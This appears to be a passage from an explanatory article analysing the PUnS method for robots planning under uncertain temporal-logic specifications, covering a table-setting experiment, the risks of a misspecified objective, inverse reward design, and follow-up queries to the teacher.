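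Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these updates still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The imagined steps don't distort the estimates, because each one uses a physical transition that happened, and the machine's response to it is deterministic. Another remedy for late rewards in the same paper is to add small rewards for progress through the machine, using a formula proven not to change which policies are optimal. Shah and Shah list such rewards as future work for PUnS.

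### The table-setting test

For the main experiment, Shah and colleagues used the belief that the inference method had learned from 30 demonstrations, because it was the most uncertain about the true formula. That formula ranked fourth among the 25 in the belief's support. On average, the belief was still 85 per cent similar to the true formula, with similarity measured as the number of clauses two formulas share divided by the number of distinct clauses across both.

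The robot's world had $2^8 = 256$ states, one for each possible set of placed pieces. Each action was an attempt to place a chosen piece. In simulation, attempts succeeded 80 per cent of the time, so setting the full table took ten attempts on average. The planner's only propositions were whether each of the eight pieces was in place. None of them covered the centrepiece rule, which concerns the wrists, so the experiment didn't test how the method handles an "always" rule.

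The 25 formulas compiled into a reward machine with 3,025 states. Even if each formula had needed only ten states, enough for one fixed sequence of eight pieces, their states could have combined in $10^{25}$ ways. Pairing the machine with the robot's world gave $3{,}025 \times 256 = 774{,}400$ states.

The robot can reach few of these pairs if all 25 formulas call for all eight pieces, as the true one does. Any formula the robot hasn't broken then shows which pieces are still missing, so until the run ends, each machine state fits only one arrangement of the table. That leaves about 3,000 reachable pairs, or about a dozen for each of the 256 arrangements. The pairs for one arrangement differ in the order the pieces arrived in. A counterfactual update revises all 3,025 machine states at each step, but only the dozen or so that fit the current arrangement can affect what the robot does.

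Shah and colleagues trained one agent with counterfactual updates and one without, both using the minimum regret criterion, and ran 50 test episodes after every training episode. They repeated the comparison ten times. The agent with counterfactual updates learned faster, and its performance varied less between training runs.

The researchers then trained agents under the most likely criterion and under the chance constrained criterion with two values of $\delta$. Each of the four policies set the table 20 times on a UR-10 robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation. The policy chose only which piece to place next, and the arm placed it using motions the researchers had already designed.

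| Criterion | Formulas kept | Machine states | Violations in 20 robot runs | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Distinct orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.1$ | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.3$ | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

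MIT News reported "six mistakes out of 20,000 tries", which matches none of the four policies.

The robot runs are weak evidence about small failure rates. A robot that failed 14 per cent of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of completing 20 runs without a mistake. The simulated runs give a much tighter estimate, but they used the same model of the world the agents trained on.

### Why the most probable formula failed

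Eight pieces can be placed in $8! = 40{,}320$ orders. The true formula requires the dinner plate, small plate and bowl to be placed in that sequence, one of their six possible orders, so 6,720 of the full orders are valid. A robot choosing at random would produce a valid order one time in six. The most likely policy did so about half the time.

Shah and colleagues explain that the top formula lacked one of the true ordering rules. Judging by the size of its reward machine, the formula seems to have contained just one ordered pair. If eight pieces can be placed in any order, the machine needs 256 states, one for each set of placed pieces. A single rule of the form "A before B" excludes the quarter of those sets that contain B without A, leaving 192. One more state for a broken formula makes 193, the number in the table. The missing rule may have been "dinner plate before small plate". If the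 formula contained only "small plate before bowl" and the robot chose evenly among the permitted pieces at each step, it would put the dinner plate down before the small plate half the time. This is close to the 49.6 per cent of simulated runs in which it got the order right.

The result for the chance constrained policy with $\delta = 0.3$ is more surprising, because the policy kept only the top three formulas, which excluded the true one, yet broke the true formula just 13 times in 20,000. Each formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", so a robot that satisfies all three obeys every clause in each of them. Together, the three must have contained the ordering rules that the top formula lacked, or stricter rules that imply them. A robot can therefore do the task correctly without keeping the true formula, provided the formulas it keeps cover the same rules.

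### Variety and risk

Shah and colleagues interpret the results as a three-way trade-off between computation, "creativity" (the number of distinct orders) and the risk of breaking the specification. The minimum-regret policy was the safest and least varied, and it needed the largest machine. In his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (2021), Shah credits PUnS with both flexibility and a low error rate, but in this experiment the criterion with the fewest errors was also the least flexible.

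The most likely policy isn't really comparable to the others on creativity. Only 6,720 orders are valid, so at least 3,495 of its 10,215 orders were wrong.

Of the other three criteria, minimum regret seems a poor choice here. With $\delta = 0.1$, the planner dropped 21 formulas with a combined probability of at most 0.1. Including them multiplied the number of machine states by almost seven. It also cut the number of distinct orders by more than half, which is the over-constraint expected from the scoring rule. Violations fell only from five to three, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap between three and 13 is harder to attribute to chance.

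The learning process may explain some of the difference in variety. The agents chose actions by a softmax rule, which picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, and Shah and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.01 when they measured the learning curves. If the final runs used the same setting, and incomplete training left the estimates for two equally good pieces 0.02 apart, the agent would favor one over the other by about seven to one. Such errors would reduce the number of distinct orders even without any extra rule. A policy that chose evenly among all 6,720 valid orders would have produced about 6,380 of them in 20,000 runs, far more than any of the three did. The softmax rule could also explain the few violations, because it never reduces the probability of a bad action to zero.

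All these comparisons use one belief about one task. Planning with four formulas worked well here because the true one ranked fourth and the most probable ones contained most of its rules. If the belief had ranked it tenth, behind formulas that all lacked the same rule, minimum regret could have been clearly the best criterion. Shah and colleagues didn't test maximum coverage on the table. If some order satisfies all 25 formulas, maximum coverage and minimum regret have the same best executions, and any difference would come from training.

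The policy's randomness helped when a piece was out of sight. The robot placed the other pieces first and then waited for the hidden one to reappear. In the case MIT News describes, the hidden piece was the fork, which isn't part of any true ordering rule. Hiding the dinner plate would have been a harder test, because the small plate and the bowl can't be placed before it.

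## How far PUnS protects against a misspecified objective

A misspecified objective is a goal, reward or specification that differs from what the person wants. PUnS can sometimes produce the right behaviour even when every rule the robot considers is incomplete. Ankit Shah gave an example in an interview for AFCEA's *Robots Can Learn by Playing Copycat with Humans*, in which the robot has three candidate formulas:

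- the dinner plate goes down before the small plate;
- the small plate goes down before the bowl;
- the dinner plate goes down before the bowl.

None of these three is the true specification, which puts the dinner plate first, the small plate second and the bowl last. But a robot that obeys all three places the pieces in that order, and Shah said this is what the PUnS system is about.

The example works because the three rules are compatible and together imply the true one. When both conditions hold, any execution that satisfies every candidate also satisfies the true formula, even if the belief gives the true formula zero probability. Leaving discounting aside, minimum regret and maximum coverage both give such an execution their highest score whatever the probabilities, so errors in the probabilities do no harm. The "most likely" criterion lacks this protection. If the robot follows only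 the first rule, it can choose any of three of the six possible orders, and two of those three are wrong.

Shah doesn't set out these conditions, and his statements about PUnS are modest. The 2019 safety poster by Shah and Shah reports that the table-setting robot "honors the most restrictive task specification", which describes what the robot did with one belief. In the AFCEA interview, Shah said that the team lacked "very strong theoretical guarantees", but he was talking about whether a robot can complete any task within a certain time, not about what happens when the belief is wrong.

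### Where the protection runs out

Removing the third rule from Shah's example changes nothing, because the other two imply it, but without the second rule the robot may put the bowl down before the small plate. If it chooses evenly between the two orders still allowed, it fails half the time. Yet both orders satisfy every candidate formula and score 1, so the robot calculates that each is certain to be acceptable. Using another criterion wouldn't help, because all four score an execution only against formulas in the support.

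Conflict between candidate formulas causes a different kind of failure. The PUnS paper by Shah and colleagues mentions two culinary experts who strongly disagree about the order of dishes and cutlery. A robot that minimises regret has to side with one of them, and it may then also ignore the other expert's remaining rules. Suppose the losing expert's formula is "cutlery before dishes, and never move the candle". Once the robot puts a dish down first, the whole formula becomes false and stays false. Moving the candle then adds no further regret, unless another candidate also forbids it.

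The scores also don't reflect how bad a violation is. Breaking a formula carries the same penalty whether the robot has put a fork down too early or knocked a candle onto the tablecloth. If a rule with probability 0.9 requires an action and a rule with probability 0.1 forbids it as dangerous, a robot that minimizes regret will take the action.

A belief over formulas does not protect against faulty propositions, because all the formulas are built from the same set. If the camera wrongly detects that the dinner plate is in place, all 25 formulas from the table-setting test progress as if it were, and the robot moves on to the small plate. If the designer has left out a proposition, as with the centrepiece in that test, no formula can refer to it.

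*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) studies how faulty propositions affect an agent whose reward machine is correct. In one task, an agent must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. Suppose it digs in a cell that it believes has a 0.3 chance of holding gold. If it treats a second dig in the same cell as independent evidence, its belief that it has found gold rises to $1-0.7^2 = 0.51$, and after $k$ digs to $1-0.7^k$. The correct probability stays at 0.3, because the cell either holds gold or doesn't. In the experiments, agents that updated their beliefs this way dug repeatedly in one cell. In a driving task, an agent that ignored its uncertainty often ran a red light in reverse, because its only camera faced forward and never saw the light.

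Even a good sensor can leave a lot of doubt about a rare event. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain coffee machines. The sensor detects a machine 99 per cent of the time when there is one, and stays silent 99 per cent of the time when there isn't. When it fires, the chance that the agent has found coffee is still only

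$$\frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 106} \approx 0.65.$$

Their system, Prob-IRM, therefore keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine instead of assuming the state is known. It also learns the machine from noisy histories. It performed about as well as agents with a correct, handwritten machine, although it needed noise-free signals of when an episode had ended and whether it had succeeded. PUnS could similarly track a belief over machine states as well as one over formulas, but this would make the planning problem larger.

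Other recent work deals with an uncertain world while taking the formula as given. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, plan for robots whose actions have uncertain effects, where only some of the uncertainty has known probabilities. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) attaches risk measures to propositions about a robot's uncertain position. These methods complement PUnS, because a robot can satisfy its formula despite every modelled disturbance and still do the wrong task. Tumova and colleagues make the broader point that strong guarantees in this field often depend on strong assumptions.

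### A written reward as evidence

The idea that a robot should doubt its stated objective is older than PUnS. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward function for a mobile robot so that it will reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on terrain of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never thought about, and it may drive straight through if it optimizes her reward as written.

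Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. If the true weights are $w^*$, the probability that the designer writes down the weights $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ holds the average feature totals that a robot following $\tilde w$ would produce in the designer's test world, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. The test world contains no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero, and every weight on lava explains her choice equally well. The robot learns that she dislikes grass but remains unsure about lava.

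Knowing this doesn't make the robot careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights $\bar w$:

$$\sum_i P(w_i)\, w_i^\top\phi = \bar w^\top\phi.$$

Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and a shortcut across one square of lava saves steps worth 2. A robot that maximizes average reward takes the shortcut, because the average weight is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of possible weights and chose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. The shortcut's worst case is 8 points worse than going around the lava, so the robot goes around.

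In simulated grid worlds, this combination kept the robot out of the lava far more reliably than following the literal reward did, even when the designer had built no lava detector. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could then mistake lava for the target. The labelling function in PUnS has the same weakness, because it maps whatever the robot meets to propositions that the designer chose beforehand.

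### What this means for minimum regret

As derived earlier, the minimum regret criterion maximises expected value, so a robot that is unsure which formula is true behaves exactly like one that is certain its teacher wants the score averaged over the possible formulas.

Averaging over possible objectives does less harm in PUnS than in the lava example. The average of several linear rewards is another linear reward, in which good and bad possibilities can cancel out, whereas an average of formulas gives its top score only to an execution that satisfies all of them. The table-setting robot obeyed improbable rules because doing so sacrificed no reward, not because it was averse to risk. Shah and colleagues call its minimum-regret policy "the most risk averse" of those they tested. That is fair if they mean it had the fewest violations, but in decision theory minimum regret is risk-neutral.

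Would a risk-averse criterion do better? Javed and colleagues maximise a blend of average and bad-case performance,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[v] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[v],$$

where $v$ is a policy's expected return under a reward function drawn from the belief. The second term, conditional value at risk, is the average of $v$ over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the probability. With $\alpha = 0.95$, it is the average over the worst 5 per cent. The designer sets $\lambda$ to decide how much the average counts against the tail. This avoids the extreme pessimism of planning for the single worst reward function.

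Simply adding this to PUnS would achieve little. An execution scores +1 or −1 on each formula, so the distribution of its scores depends only on the total probability of the formulas it satisfies. An execution with a higher total does at least as well on average and in the tail, so the blend never ranks it lower. The tail term matters only if the robot randomises, and then it can make things worse. In Case 4, a robot that considered only the worst 10 per cent would choose by a fair coin toss, as a minimax-regret planner would, and would have the same higher chance of failure.

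Risk aversion becomes useful once violations can differ in severity. Suppose a robot can reach across a candle to finish the table. Candidate formulas with total probability 0.95 allow this and score it +1, while one with probability 0.05 forbids it as a fire hazard and scores it −10. Stopping to ask the teacher scores 0. Reaching across has an expected score of $0.95-0.5 = 0.45$, so an expected-value planner chooses it. With $\alpha = 0.95$ the tail term is −10, and the robot stops to ask unless $\lambda$ is above about 0.96. To represent these differences in severity, PUnS would need a penalty for each formula, and probably for each clause.

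Caution can also make a planner miss good outcomes. In the lava example, a worst-case planner would avoid the square even if it held gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to handling misspecified objectives. They also say that their method can't perform well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. A PUnS robot can do without the true formula in its support only if the formulas it does have imply the missing rule.

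### Asking the teacher

Shah and colleagues raise the opposite objection in their paper on interactive training, warning that a robot trying to satisfy many candidate formulas may over-constrain the task by obeying rules the teacher never intended. When Shah spoke to AFCEA, an expert had no ideal way to correct this beyond giving more demonstrations, and Shah named refining the robot's belief as one of the next steps. In the interactive method, the robot performs the task in a way it is unsure about and asks the teacher whether that was acceptable.

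The robot can read its doubt directly from the reward. Under minimum regret, an execution that satisfies formulas with total probability $p$ earns $R = 2p-1$, so the probability that it is acceptable is

$$p = \frac{1+R}{2}.$$

The table-setting version of the two-formula belief gives probability 0.7 to "place the bowl" and 0.3 to "place the plate, then the bowl". Both formulas forbid placing the fork. An execution can end in three ways:

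| What the robot places | Reward | Probability that it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The plate, then the bowl | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The bowl without the plate | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| The fork | −1.0 | 0 |

The robot picks the ending with a probability closest to 0.5, which also has the reward closest to zero. Here it places the bowl alone. If the teacher accepts this, the looser formula becomes more probable, and if not, the stricter one does. The robot would learn nothing from either of the other endings, because the two formulas give the same result for each. To carry out the query, the planner keeps the reward machine but changes its rewards to +1 for the chosen ending, 0 along the way to it and −1 everywhere else.

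This is a sensible reply to the objection, but it has limits. The robot can ask only about points on which its candidate formulas disagree, so a rule missing from all of them will rarely come up except by accident. To ask, the robot also has to do something that, by its own estimate, may well be wrong, which is harmless when it is placing a bowl but not when it might drive into lava. After the questions, the robot goes back to the minimum-regret criterion, so, discounting aside, it will still put the plate down first however improbable the stricter formula has become. The over-constraint then ends only when the unwanted formula drops out of the support, which can happen because the support comes from a finite random sample.

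### Confident error, and a test with people

Shah and colleagues tested the method in simulations with up to five places to visit and five threats to avoid. Each run began with two correct demonstrations. Between one and six further executions followed, which were either queries the learner chose, random actions it performed for the teacher to judge, or more correct demonstrations. The researchers ran 200 trials for each number of extra executions, with a new true formula each time.

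Learners that chose their own queries formed the beliefs most similar to the true formula, and their lead grew with the number of executions. Learners that saw only demonstrations became about as certain, but their beliefs were less accurate. Shah and colleagues suggest that several identical demonstrations can make the inference assign high probability to an over-constrained formula. The likelihood is also higher for stricter formulas, which adds to the problem. A query can produce the missing counterexample, an execution that breaks an unnecessary rule and still gets the teacher's approval.

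A robot in this position can't tell from its own certainty that it has a rule wrong. The effect of the error depends on the rule. An unnecessary ordering rule mostly reduces the variety of ways the robot does the task, while misplaced confidence in one side of a conflict can make it fail the task.

The simulations favored the method in two ways. The researchers drew each true formula from the priors of their own inference method, so it always fitted the template, and the simulated teacher never made a mistake. In a later study with people, 15 participants taught a robot in person (hardware failures ended three other sessions), and 12 more taught it remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each participant gave two demonstrations, judged three queries and then watched three test executions.

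The robot had two tasks, both with five objects. Twenty-one people taught the first, in which the robot had to place the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order, and could place the fork and knife at any point. Six people taught the second, in which it had to place the dinner plate and then the bowl. The fork and knife were optional and the small plate was forbidden.

The robot made no mistakes in the 81 test executions, even though its most probable formula was wrong for seven of the 21 people who taught the first task and four of the six who taught the second. In six of those 11 cases, the formula differed from the true one by a single clause. So the robot often set the table correctly without identifying the right rule, much as in Shah's example of the three incomplete rules.

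The perfect record is weaker evidence about over-constraint, the problem the questions were meant to address. A robot that always put the fork down before the knife would have passed every test of the first task, and one that never touched the optional cutlery would have passed the second. The median similarity between the robot's belief and the true formula, 0.83, is more informative, but the study had no comparison group that gave five demonstrations and answered no questions, so only the simulations show that the queries helped.

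Some newer systems look for the missing information in the robot's surroundings. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged robot instructions such as "locate the barrel with the hazardous content", without telling it where the barrels were or what counted as a hazard. Their system, CLUE, uses a large language model to propose what the instruction might mean. The robot then inspects objects, moves coverings out of the way and revises its hypotheses. Unlike a PUnS robot, one using CLUE can form a new interpretation partway through a task, but CLUE doesn't assign probabilities to the alternatives.

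CLUE completed 13 of 15 tasks. A version with step-by-step instructions completed 14, and a planner that couldn't revise its plan completed 3. The team ran each task only once, so the gap between 13 and 14 means little, but the gap between 13 and 3 is large. In one of its two failures, CLUE misunderstood the goal. When asked for something to carry a robot outside, it suggested a packing box instead of a cart. CLUE can move, inspect, grasp, place, search its map and give a final answer, but it has no action for asking the person what they meant.
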